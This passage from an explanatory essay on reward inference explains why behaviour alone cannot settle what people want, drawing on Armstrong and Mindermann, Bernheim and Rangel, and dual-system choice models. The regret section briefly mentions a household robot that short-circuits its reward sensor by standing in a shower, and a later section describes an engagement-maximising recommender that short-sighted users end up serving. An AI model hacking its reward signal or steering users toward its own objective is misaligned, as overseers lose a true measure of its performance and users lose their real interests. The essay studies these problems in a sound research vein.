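The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed every biased person was Boltzmann-rational. The harm was far larger than any difference between the biases, and in some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior.

The viewer's nights show how evidence can leave an observer worse off than having none. If the viewer really wants to sleep, an observer who starts with even odds has a log loss of 0.69. After watching those nights, an observer using the Boltzmann model puts the odds at 1,024 to one in favour of watching, which raises the log loss to 6.93.

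Chan and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal, because a Boltzmann-rational person would choose the nearby reward only if the distant one were not much better.

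In many of the tests, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming a roughly similar bias also helped when the person looked only a few steps ahead and the observer assumed heavy discounting, or the reverse. For a viewer whose real temptation is 1.2, assuming 0.8 gives a gap of 0.11 in favour of sleep, which is too small but in the right direction. Assuming 0.4 also reduces the error, but still implies that the viewer prefers watching.

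These results look more encouraging than those of Shah and colleagues because Chan and colleagues gave the observer the choice model and an exact calculation. They measured how much an observer could gain from knowing the bias, while Shah and colleagues measured how much of that gain a network could achieve when it had to learn the bias first.

### Small errors in the model and large errors in the reward

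Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one result suggesting that it does and another suggesting that it may not.

The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observations, a possible human policy can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, as if a driver were far more likely to turn the wheel by 10.37 degrees than by 10.36. Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to behave like this.

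The good news requires an assumption that rules out such cases, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less, raising it further must not make them choose vanilla more. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[D_KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. On the right, D_KL measures how far the model's predicted probabilities π̃ are from the person's real ones π*, averaged over the situations the person faces. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to reward. Improving the model lowers this upper bound on the error, which is a good reason to keep working on human models.

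A bound on the error doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Suppose the viewer prefers sleep by 0.51 and faces a temptation of 1.2. Given the true reward, a model that leaves out temptation predicts an episode on about 37% of nights instead of 67%, a divergence of 0.17. The reward it infers favours watching by 0.69, which is off by 1.2, so the squared error is 1.44. The theorem allows an error of this size, and a machine acting on the inferred reward would start every episode.

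Skalse and Abate ask exactly which errors a choice model tolerates. If the aim is only to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model tolerates any behaviour in which the person tries every action sometimes and takes the best action more often than any other. That covers many kinds of random error but excludes the viewer who wants to sleep and usually watches instead. If the aim is to rank all possible policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. The model of exact optimality tolerates no error for either aim.

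Assuming the same β in every situation can also produce the wrong ranking if people judge some comparisons more carefully than others, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows. Suppose judges compare three answers, A, B and C, a hundred times per pair. A is the best, but its advantage is hard to notice, so it beats B and C by only 52 to 48 each. B's advantage over C is smaller but obvious, so B wins 60 to 40. The majority is right about every pair. But when each pair has the same number of comparisons, the standard fit, which uses the Boltzmann formula for two options, ranks answers by total wins, and this puts B first with 108 wins to A's 104. Xing also analysed human votes between language models on the site Chatbot Arena, and found more inconsistency around cycles of comparisons than chance would explain. No single set of scores can represent that pattern, however many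 votes researchers collect.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can, in the worst case, produce a reward function that has almost nothing in common with the true one. This can happen because some rewards cancel out. With γ = 0.99, a gain of 990 today followed by a loss of 1,000 tomorrow is worth nothing, so a person who discounts at that rate behaves the same whether or not her reward function includes the pair. For a machine that plans with γ = 0.98, the same pair is worth 10, and scaling it up can make it worth any larger amount. The machine can't tell from her behaviour which of these reward functions is hers, but its plans depend on which one it uses. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about where actions lead.

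Hong and colleagues apply their linear bound to short-sighted discounting, which is compatible with this result because they assume that only one reward function best fits the person's behaviour. That assumption excludes the cancelling pairs. A designer can get some of the same protection by restricting the possible reward functions in advance, for instance by allowing rewards only for arriving at a destination, but the protection then depends on how well the designer chooses the candidates.

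Even the right model of discounting may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people whose preferences reverse over time, such as someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising. They prove that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally contains too little information to identify the best policy. Chan and colleagues' observer did well with hyperbolic discounters, but it had only 64 reward functions to choose from.

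### Where the true reward comes from

To score an inferred reward, researchers need a true one to compare it with. Chan and colleagues considered asking people for examples of their behaviour and for their reward functions. But the experimenters would have to work out those reward functions from what people did or reported, using assumptions about the biases that affect both. If those assumptions were wrong, Chan and colleagues write, "we would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences". So they wrote the reward functions themselves and simulated the people, as Shah and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues did. Hong and colleagues also use some human demonstrations, but these come from control tasks, where researchers can specify the goal.

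In a simulation, the true reward is the number the program uses to generate behaviour. The program has no step for approving or rejecting that reward on reflection, so the simulated driver who swerves off the road never reconsiders how much she cares about speed. A low log loss means that the observer found the number. Treating it as an endorsed preference assumes that a real person's errors all lie in planning and that they would stand by the reward they plan for. This assumption fails for someone who plans well towards a goal they would reject on reflection.

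In the simulations, the experimenter also chooses which bias the person has. An experimenter could program one viewer who prefers watching by 0.69 and feels no temptation, and another who prefers sleep by 0.51 but faces a temptation of 1.2. Both would watch on two nights out of three. A plain Boltzmann model recovers the first viewer's reward but gets the second's backwards, while a model that assumes a temptation of 1.2 recovers the second's but gets the first's backwards. The experimenter knows which model is correct for each simulated viewer, but a real viewer with the same thirty nights of choices could be either one.

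## Finding out what behaviour cannot settle

The two simulated viewers have opposite preferences but leave the same record, and a longer record would not separate them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They conclude that even with a strong preference for simple explanations, this observer could not work out what the person wants without adding assumptions that no amount of watching could supply. They prove part of this and argue informally for the rest.

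### A planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function with scores between −1 and 1. The *planner* p, their term for the choice model, contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. A pair is *compatible* with a person's policy π if applying p to R produces that policy:

p(R) = π

The cyclist takes the river path only when it is dry. Her behaviour fits a reward that favours the river on dry evenings, paired with a planner that always picks the better route. It also fits a reward that favours the road in all weathers, paired with a planner that copies the other cyclists, who ride by the river when it is dry.

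The observer already knows π and can predict every ride, so another year of watching would add nothing. IRL also has other ambiguities, such as the scale of the rewards, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that some remain even when the observer knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's is worse because seeing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily reduce it.

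### Every reward fits every policy

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The cyclist's rides are therefore compatible with loving the river, hating it, or wanting to get home as late as possible.

Nobody would seriously propose that planner, but it is part of one of three pairs of planner and reward that anyone can build from any policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. One pair uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and another uses its opposite, which takes the action with the lowest.

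| Planner | Reward | What the cyclist wants | What a machine that maximises the reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | Zero everywhere | Nothing | Anything, since every outcome scores the same |
| Greedy | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | To do exactly what she does | Keeps her doing it |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | To avoid everything she does | Stops her doing it |

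Every sensible pair of planner and reward also has a reversed version. If −p is the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. So if the cyclist's rides are consistent with liking the riverside and planning well, they are equally consistent with disliking it and planning as badly as possible.

Rawat and Rust's example of a reward that only restates the behaviour showed a similar weakness in standard IRL methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if a person doesn't choose the way a maximum entropy model assumes, the reward the model finds may not be the person's own.

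### Half of the worst regret

A machine that can't identify the reward might still try to act safely. Armstrong and Mindermann measure safety by *regret*, the reward that the best policy would earn minus the reward that the machine's policy earns:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V^π(R)

Here π is the machine's policy. They take their bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which studies machines whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The designers know the shower reading is false. But if the robot has no information about which readings are false, it can't rule out that the shower reading is true and the reading it gets for baking cakes is false.

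The bound is that for any policy π, there is a reward function under which π has at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R)

The proof compares a reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose under R the best policy earns M, the worst earns m and the machine's policy earns G. The machine's regret is then M − G. If the true reward is −R, the best policy earns −m and the machine's earns −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Taking the R with the largest M − m gives the bound.

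Suppose a machine knows only that either watching or sleep is better for the viewer, by up to one point a night. It risks losing one point if it always starts an episode or always turns the television off. It can reduce the risk to half a point by tossing a coin, and no other policy does better.

The bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that large regret is likely. It also wasn't new. In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, one reviewer remarked that the bound had needed little work to transfer from Everitt and colleagues, and advised putting more emphasis on the result about simplicity.

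### Why the shortest explanation doesn't help

Results like these usually disappear once we prefer simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. A planner with the cyclist's whole routine written into it looks like the sort of complicated explanation the principle should reject. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

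Adding a short instruction to apply p to R turns a program for any compatible pair (p, R) into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs, so these pairs cannot be much more complex than the policy.

For example, suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes 1,000,000 bits and each conversion adds at most 100. Every compatible pair then takes at least 999,900 bits, and a degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100, so the degenerate pairs are within 200 bits of the simplest compatible pair.

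This argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language that writes the sensible pair as a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which short programs can perform operations such as applying a planner or changing a sign. Under that condition, they prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs, and that a sensible pair and its reverse have similar complexity. A simplicity rule might still favour the sensible pair over its reverse by a few bits, but switching to another reasonable language could easily change the lengths by as much.

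They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet this requirement.

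### The complexity of a reasonable pair

The proofs show that degenerate pairs are simple. Occam's razor favours them over a reasonable pair only if the reasonable pair is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove. By "reasonable" they mean consistent with human judgements about what is rational. They don't define the term formally, because a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

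Their main argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of information about human error. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible. Degenerate pairs don't need this information because they count either none of a person's actions as mistakes or all of them.

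Armstrong and Mindermann add that behaviour alone doesn't determine what people count as a mistake. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A reasonable pair would therefore include information about whoever judged it reasonable. After centuries of work on rationality, nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving such a pair from behaviour.

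If this is right, a reasonable pair could easily take 1,000 more bits to describe than a degenerate one. A rule that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit would then favour the degenerate pair by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one.

But these arguments show only that a reasonable pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the alternatives. If brains combine something like wants with something like a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain the reasonable pair, and building a degenerate pair from it would add a few bits. Occam's razor would then favour the reasonable pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems don't exclude this. The best evidence against it is that nobody has found a short way to calculate from behaviour alone which actions are mistakes. This makes it plausible that the reasonable pair is more complex, as conjectured, but doesn't prove it.

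The NeurIPS reviewers also disagreed about this part. One thought an earlier draft made a strong assumption about complexity without justifying it, but found the later explanation convincing. Another objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any human data. That is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the theorems, which hold for any policy.

### A theory with angels in it

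Everything we observe has rival explanations, not just behaviour, and physicists manage well enough despite this. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why preferences are a special case. It compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the relative probability of the two theories, but an engineer can use either one because they give the same predictions.

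Two accounts of someone's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, yet a machine may act very differently depending on which one it maximises. A commenter on the post describes a person who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. On one account, drinking coffee is a mistake. On another, the mistake is not trying heroin, since anyone who tried it would then behave as if they wanted it. Both accounts can fit everything the person does, but a machine using the first would cut down the person's coffee, while a machine using the second would supply heroin.

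### Restricting the planners

In practice, researchers never consider every possible planner. Evans and colleagues allowed for false beliefs and three ways of discounting, and Chan and colleagues studied eight biases. With so few planners to consider, researchers can use behaviour to distinguish between many reward functions. This is a good objection to reading the theorem as proof that IRL can never work.

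A commenter on Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, objects that one example is enough to reject the anti-rational pairs. That morning the commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. They argue that more tests of this kind would remove most of the other dangerous rewards. Armstrong agrees that particular rewards are easy to reject. But he thinks so many would remain that anyone who added enough constraints to leave only the right one would in effect have written that reward by hand.

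The two never agree on how many constraints would be enough. An anti-rational person who wanted to be stabbed would also make a sandwich. The commenter can reject that explanation only because they already know they didn't want to be stabbed, and their behaviour doesn't show that.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of knowledge a *normative assumption*. It concerns which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observed behaviour alone can't supply it. They compare the need for such assumptions to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Any short list of planners contains normative assumptions, whether or not the researcher who wrote it thinks of them that way.

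*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows how much such an assumption can add. If an observer assumes only that a person eventually learns to act well, the observer can work out which action the person prefers in each state but can learn nothing general about the rest of their preferences. Assuming Boltzmann rationality allows guarantees about the whole reward function. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action, which is strange to assume about someone who is still learning.

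A wrong assumption can be worse than none, even one as weak as the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Another commenter on Armstrong's post imagines that human actions, for reasons nobody yet understands, are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine that assumed people do better than chance could then infer that they want that future.

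A comment on *reward learning summary* makes a more general proposal, which is to give each planner a prior probability based on the average reward it would earn with a randomly chosen reward function. The commenter calls this an evolutionary prior, since planners that usually succeed are more likely to exist. It would assign much lower probability to planners that ignore rewards or try to minimise them. This is still a normative assumption, though a fairly mild one.

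### How people read each other

People constantly infer what others want, usually well enough to live together. Someone who sees a friend run for a bus and miss it infers that the friend wanted to catch it. If people can do this, it seems that the information must be in the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. If people agree about what others want, they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, and they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is also behaviour, and a listener has to make assumptions about when people are sincere and how well they know themselves.

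When a model agrees with human judges in tests such as those by Evans and colleagues, it has probably captured some of the assumptions people share. That helps a designer, but it isn't independent evidence that the assumptions are correct. The differences between American and Indian explanations also suggest that people don't share all such assumptions.

A designer could look inside the person's head instead. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat Alice's cards, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand, and whoever has the better cards takes the money. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and infer from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Calling is rational under both possible rewards, even though they are exact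 opposites in this hand.

An observer who could read Alice's thoughts as a program might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, which would suggest that she wants money. But the observer must assume that the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as one possible source of normative assumptions, so evidence from inside the head needs interpreting too.

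Armstrong's post has a simpler example in which the observer knows an agent's entire program. The agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another button until the outsider flips the switch again. The same program fits three accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press the first button, and the switch forces it to stop. It may want to press the second, and the switch allows it to do so. Or the switch may change what it wants.

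### Two readings of the same viewer

The viewer's record has the same problem, even though the competing explanations are ordinary. At β = 1, the 20 episodes in 30 nights give log-odds of 0.69 in favour of watching, and the 6 in 30 morning decisions give log-odds of 1.39 in favour of sleep.

In Reading A, the morning choices reflect what is better for the viewer, which is sleep by 1.39, and a temptation to watch affects the choices made at night. In Reading B, the night choices reflect what is better, which is watching by 0.69, and an *aspiration bias* affects the morning choices. This bias is a pull towards choosing what the sort of person the viewer would like to be would choose.

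| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Better option | Sleep, by 1.39 | Watching, by 0.69 |
| Bias at night | 2.08 towards watching | None |
| Bias in the morning | None | 2.08 towards sleep |
| Log-odds of watching at night | −1.39 + 2.08 = 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Log-odds of watching, chosen in the morning | −1.39 | 0.69 − 2.08 = −1.39 |
| Predicted episodes, night and morning | 20 and 6 | 20 and 6 |

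Economists know this ambiguity well. Bernheim (2011), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, lists several interpretations of a standard model of people who give extra weight to the present. One is that people have a "present bias" when they choose on the spot, and another is that they have an "intellectualization bias" when they choose in advance. Both interpretations fit the same formula, but they differ about what is good for the person.

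There are also many readings between A and B. If the temptation and the aspiration bias are equally strong, at 1.04 each, sleep is better by 0.35. Any gap between sleep and watching fits the record if the designer adjusts both biases to match. For instance, sleep could be better by 5 if the viewer's pull towards watching were 5.69 at night and 3.61 in the morning. So the theorem that any reward fits any behaviour applies to a record with two kinds of choice and an apparently sensible formula for bias.

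Preferring simple explanations doesn't help us choose between A and B, because each has one preference and one bias of the same size. The evolutionary prior doesn't help either, provided that random rewards favour watching as often as sleeping and both times of day count equally.

Assuming that the viewer is nearly rational can settle which reading to choose, but the choice depends on how the designer measures rationality. The viewer chose the worse option 26 times out of 60 under Reading A and 34 times under Reading B, so a designer who wants to attribute as few mistakes as possible will choose A. But each mistake loses the viewer 1.39 in reward under A and only 0.69 under B, for total losses of about 36 and 24, so a designer who wants to minimise lost reward will choose B.

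*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) describes the circularity behind this. Economists often identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, but they infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. Here, treating the nights as mistakes gives a preference for sleep, which confirms that the nights were mistakes. Treating the mornings as mistakes would confirm itself in the same way.

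### What the assistant should do

Suppose an assistant has to decide tonight whether to start another episode or turn the television off. It gives Reading A a probability of q and Reading B a probability of 1 − q. Turning the television off gains 1.39 if A is right and loses 0.69 if B is right, so it is the better choice when

1.39q − 0.69(1 − q) > 0

which means that q must be above 1/3. The threshold is below one half because the assistant loses twice as much by wrongly starting an episode as by wrongly turning the television off.

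More choices of these two kinds will never change q. Both readings give the viewer a two-in-three chance of choosing an episode on any night and a one-in-five chance on any morning, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged after each choice. An assistant that begins with q at 0.3 will still be starting episodes after ten years of data, and one that begins with q at 0.4 will still be turning the television off. Their designers have effectively decided between watching and sleep, though each may believe that the assistant learned the preference from the viewer.

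The assistant can't avoid the decision by letting the viewer choose, because it still has to decide when to ask. If A is right and the randomness in the viewer's choices is error, the viewer loses an average of 0.92 a night by choosing at night and 0.28 by choosing in the morning. If B is right, the viewer loses 0.23 by choosing at night and 0.55 by choosing in the morning. Asking in the morning is again better only if q is above 1/3.

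The choice of reading also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. Under Reading A, a service that asks about the next episode at midnight comes closer to overriding the viewer's reward function than one that asks at breakfast, and under Reading B the reverse is true.

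The threshold of 1/3 assumes that a point of reward is worth the same under both readings. The viewer's choices can't establish this because, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes, rescaling the rewards can leave behaviour unchanged if the noise is rescaled too. Suppose β is 1 under Reading A but 0.5 under Reading B. Under B, watching is then better by 1.39 and the aspiration bias is 4.16, but the predictions don't change. The two possible losses are now equal, so the threshold rises to 1/2, and an assistant with q at 0.4 would start the episode instead of turning the television off.

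## Deciding which choices count as mistakes

More records of the viewer's choices would not settle what the assistant should do, so someone has to decide which choices to treat as mistakes. Welfare economists face the same decision whenever people choose inconsistently. Their proposals, and related ones from philosophy and psychology, use different standards. A choice might count as a mistake because it conflicts with the person's other choices, the preferences of an imagined error-free version of the person, the desires the person wants to have, or the judgement of a more reflective part of the mind. A designer's choice of standard can therefore change what the assistant aims for, even when the data stay the same.

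### Choice without hidden preferences

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) keep choice as the standard for welfare, but suggest that choices are a good guide "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Bernheim elsewhere describes this as defining welfare directly in terms of choice. Under this approach, nobody has to work out what a person really wants when their choices conflict.

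Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the options available and an *ancillary condition*, such as the order of the options, the default or the time of the decision. An ancillary condition may affect what the person picks, but someone choosing on their behalf should ignore it. Option x ranks above option y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

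Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit, whichever comes first in the line, but never takes soup if he can have either. Cake and fruit then both rank above soup, and neither ranks above the other. A machine that fetches his lunch could bring cake or fruit, but not soup.

This ranking can't be circular, even if the man's choices are. If it put A above B, B above C and C above A, he could choose nothing when offered all three, because each would be ruled out by another. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion ranks more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. They show that treating every choice as correct gives almost the right answer when a person's inconsistencies are small.

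They suggest separating ancillary conditions from features of the options by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is a feature of the option. The cake's place in the line matters only to the man walking past it, so it is an ancillary condition. The hour is harder to classify. If the viewer enjoys the series more at midnight than they can imagine at breakfast, part of the difference between night and morning is a feature of the episode.

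The main weakness of P\* is that it often leaves options unranked. Taken literally, it would rank nothing for a Boltzmann-rational person, who has some chance of picking every option, so an analyst has to remove the noise first. Even then, P\* ranks neither watching nor sleep above the other, because the viewer favours watching at night and sleep in the morning.

The criterion can also fail to rank two plans when the answer looks easy. Suppose a person with present bias counts any reward after today at 95% of its value, however long the delay. Bernheim and Rangel show that plan A ranks above plan B only if A still wins when its rewards shrink by 5% for each day of delay, compounded, while B's later rewards shrink by 5% only once. A reward of 100 in two days then counts for about 90, so it ranks above 30 today. The same reward in 30 days counts for about 21, so it doesn't rank above 30 today,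 because a long series of slightly biased daily decisions could lead the person to take the 30. The criterion therefore suits choices with short delays better than saving for retirement.

### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel reduce this ambiguity by discarding choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. Someone may overlook an option, forget a relevant fact or wrongly predict the consequences. Bernheim and Rangel call such situations suspect, and they define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that are not suspect. For example, American visitors to Britain are often hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. They wrongly believe the road is clear, and stepping out would have been reasonable if it were.

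Evidence other than choices can show that a situation is suspect. Suppose someone chooses x after hearing the alternatives described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye test shows that the person is blind, the first choice is the better guide to what they want. Bernheim and Rangel argue similarly about addiction, citing evidence that repeated drug use disrupts a brain system that forecasts rewards, but only when cues linked to the drug are present. They would therefore discard choices made near those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. When almost all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, they suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound.

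This standard helps by turning much of the dispute into a question about attention and belief, which people with different values can investigate together. Where they still disagree, they can calculate the result with and without the suspect choices. A designer could likewise check whether a learned reward function ranks the options differently when the midnight choices are left out.

But the standard covers only failures to understand the options. A viewer's choice is suspect if they underestimate how tired they will be tomorrow, but not if they predict the tiredness correctly and watch anyway, even when they regret it every morning.

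Bernheim and Rangel consider other reasons for discarding choices and find problems with each. An analyst could keep only choices that are consistent with one another, but any behaviour is consistent if the analyst looks at a small enough part of it. The analyst could instead follow what the person does most often and ignore the exceptions, much as a Boltzmann model does. But the result depends on how the analyst counts, and the person may think most clearly on the rare occasions when they choose differently.

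### The rational agent inside the person

A more ambitious approach tries to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, a picture they find problematic as both psychology and philosophy.

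Suppose the man in the cafeteria knows exactly what is on offer, has plenty of time and makes no error of logic. He still can't work out by logic alone whether to prefer cake or fruit. Seeing the cake first may simply make him want cake. If so, he might reason better and still rank the two differently when the line is arranged differently, and anyone who asks what he would choose "without bias" is assuming that there is an answer.

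IRL with a model of bias has the same structure. The reward function is the inner agent, with a complete and consistent ranking, and the choice model is the shell that distorts it. When the designer added a temptation term to the equation for the viewer's nights, the equation already assumed a fixed difference in value between watching and sleep. Fitting the equation doesn't test that assumption, because it produces a number for the difference whether or not the viewer has one.

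Hausman, the critic of revealed preference discussed earlier, questioned this attack. He separated it into three claims: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He also distinguished his own account of welfare from the one under attack. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. (An "Econ" is the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) The disagreement is partly about what a purified preference is, and *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) reports that behavioural economists have no explicit consensus on that.

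Separating the claims is useful because one can be true even if another is false. Correcting the tourist's error requires only that she prefers crossing safely to being hit, and she can have that preference without a complete ranking of everything else. The criticism is much stronger against a reward function that is supposed to rank every option in every situation.

### Wanting to have a different desire

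The person could also supply the standard for what counts as a mistake. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting to do something from wanting to have a certain desire, which he called a *second-order desire*. A stronger kind, the *second-order volition*, is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's example of someone with a second-order desire but no such volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

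Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants the desire to abstain to win. The willing addict is glad to have the craving. The third, whom he called a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins. All three could leave the same record of drug use, but only the unwilling addict acts against a desire they identify with. Frankfurt was explaining free will and what makes someone a person, so using his distinction to judge what would be good for someone requires a further argument.

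The viewer who wants to be someone who sleeps seems to have a second-order volition. If the designer adopts it as the standard, the machine will count the late episodes as mistakes and infer a preference for sleep. The viewer, rather than the designer, then decides which of their desires to discount. But people also absorb second-order desires from those around them. Someone whose family despised idleness may wish they never wanted to rest, and a machine that acted on this wish could make them miserable.

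It is also unclear why a desire about desires should have more authority than any other desire. If its authority depends on a third-order desire, that desire's authority will depend on a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. That may describe how people settle such conflicts, but a person can commit decisively to a goal they would have dropped after more thought.

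Bernheim and Rangel find the same regress when people choose between their own choices. Suppose the viewer can decide at breakfast whether the breakfast choice or the midnight choice will control the television. Like the breakfast choice, this decision is made away from the temptation and the enjoyment, so it isn't a neutral way to settle between the two. Choices at different levels can also conflict indefinitely, and the choices alone don't determine which level is final.

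### Models with two systems

Some researchers assume in their models that a person's reflective judgment has authority over their impulses. They divide the person into an impulsive system and a reflective one, as in the earlier model of a viewer who can't stop watching, and call these system 1 and system 2, as psychologists do.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies a user and an engagement-maximising recommendation algorithm. The user's fully rational system 2 decides whether to start on an item, and their impulsive system 1 determines how long they stay. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also likes a distracting singer. Suppose the singer keeps them listening for an average of ten songs and calm music for four. If they accept whatever the algorithm offers, it gets more engagement by playing the singer. To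 make calm music the more engaging choice, they have to accept the singer less than 40% of the time, and lose whatever enjoyment they would have got from the refused songs.

Shirali finds that only users who look far enough ahead will accept this burden. Users who are more short-sighted end up serving the algorithm's objective instead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no direct benefit, greatly reduces how far ahead users have to look.

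The model assumes that system 2's reward is the user's true interest. The same person may want the singer when relaxing, and Shirali allows for this by treating them as a different type of user in that session. Likewise, the viewer at midnight may now want to relax, or may still want to sleep and be giving in. The modeller has to decide which description applies before using the model to infer the viewer's true interest.

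Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, combine the systems in a single formula:

P(x) = (1 − α) w(x) / Σ w(y) + α · 1[x is system 2's favourite]

The sum covers every available option y, and the last term equals α for system 2's favourite and zero for everything else. System 2 takes control with probability α and picks its favourite. Otherwise, system 1 picks each option with probability proportional to its weight w, which can reflect how noticeable or familiar the option is. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from sets of two and three options uniquely determine α, the weights and system 2's ranking.

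The viewer's nights show how a third option can help. Suppose α is 0.2 and the viewer can sometimes read a book instead.

| | System 2 prefers sleep | System 2 prefers watching |
|---|---|---|
| System 1's weights for watching, sleep, reading | 5, 1, 2 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Chosen when reading is unavailable: watching, sleep | 67%, 33% | 67%, 33% |
| Chosen when reading is available: watching, sleep, reading | 50%, 30%, 20% | 55%, 25%, 20% |

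With two options, the columns predict the same choices. When reading is added as a third option, it takes choices only from system 1, so the share of system 2's favourite rises relative to its rival. An observer could therefore learn which option system 2 prefers, although telling these two columns apart with confidence would take several hundred nights. This is compatible with the theorem that behaviour alone can't identify preferences, because the formula already restricts how the viewer can err.

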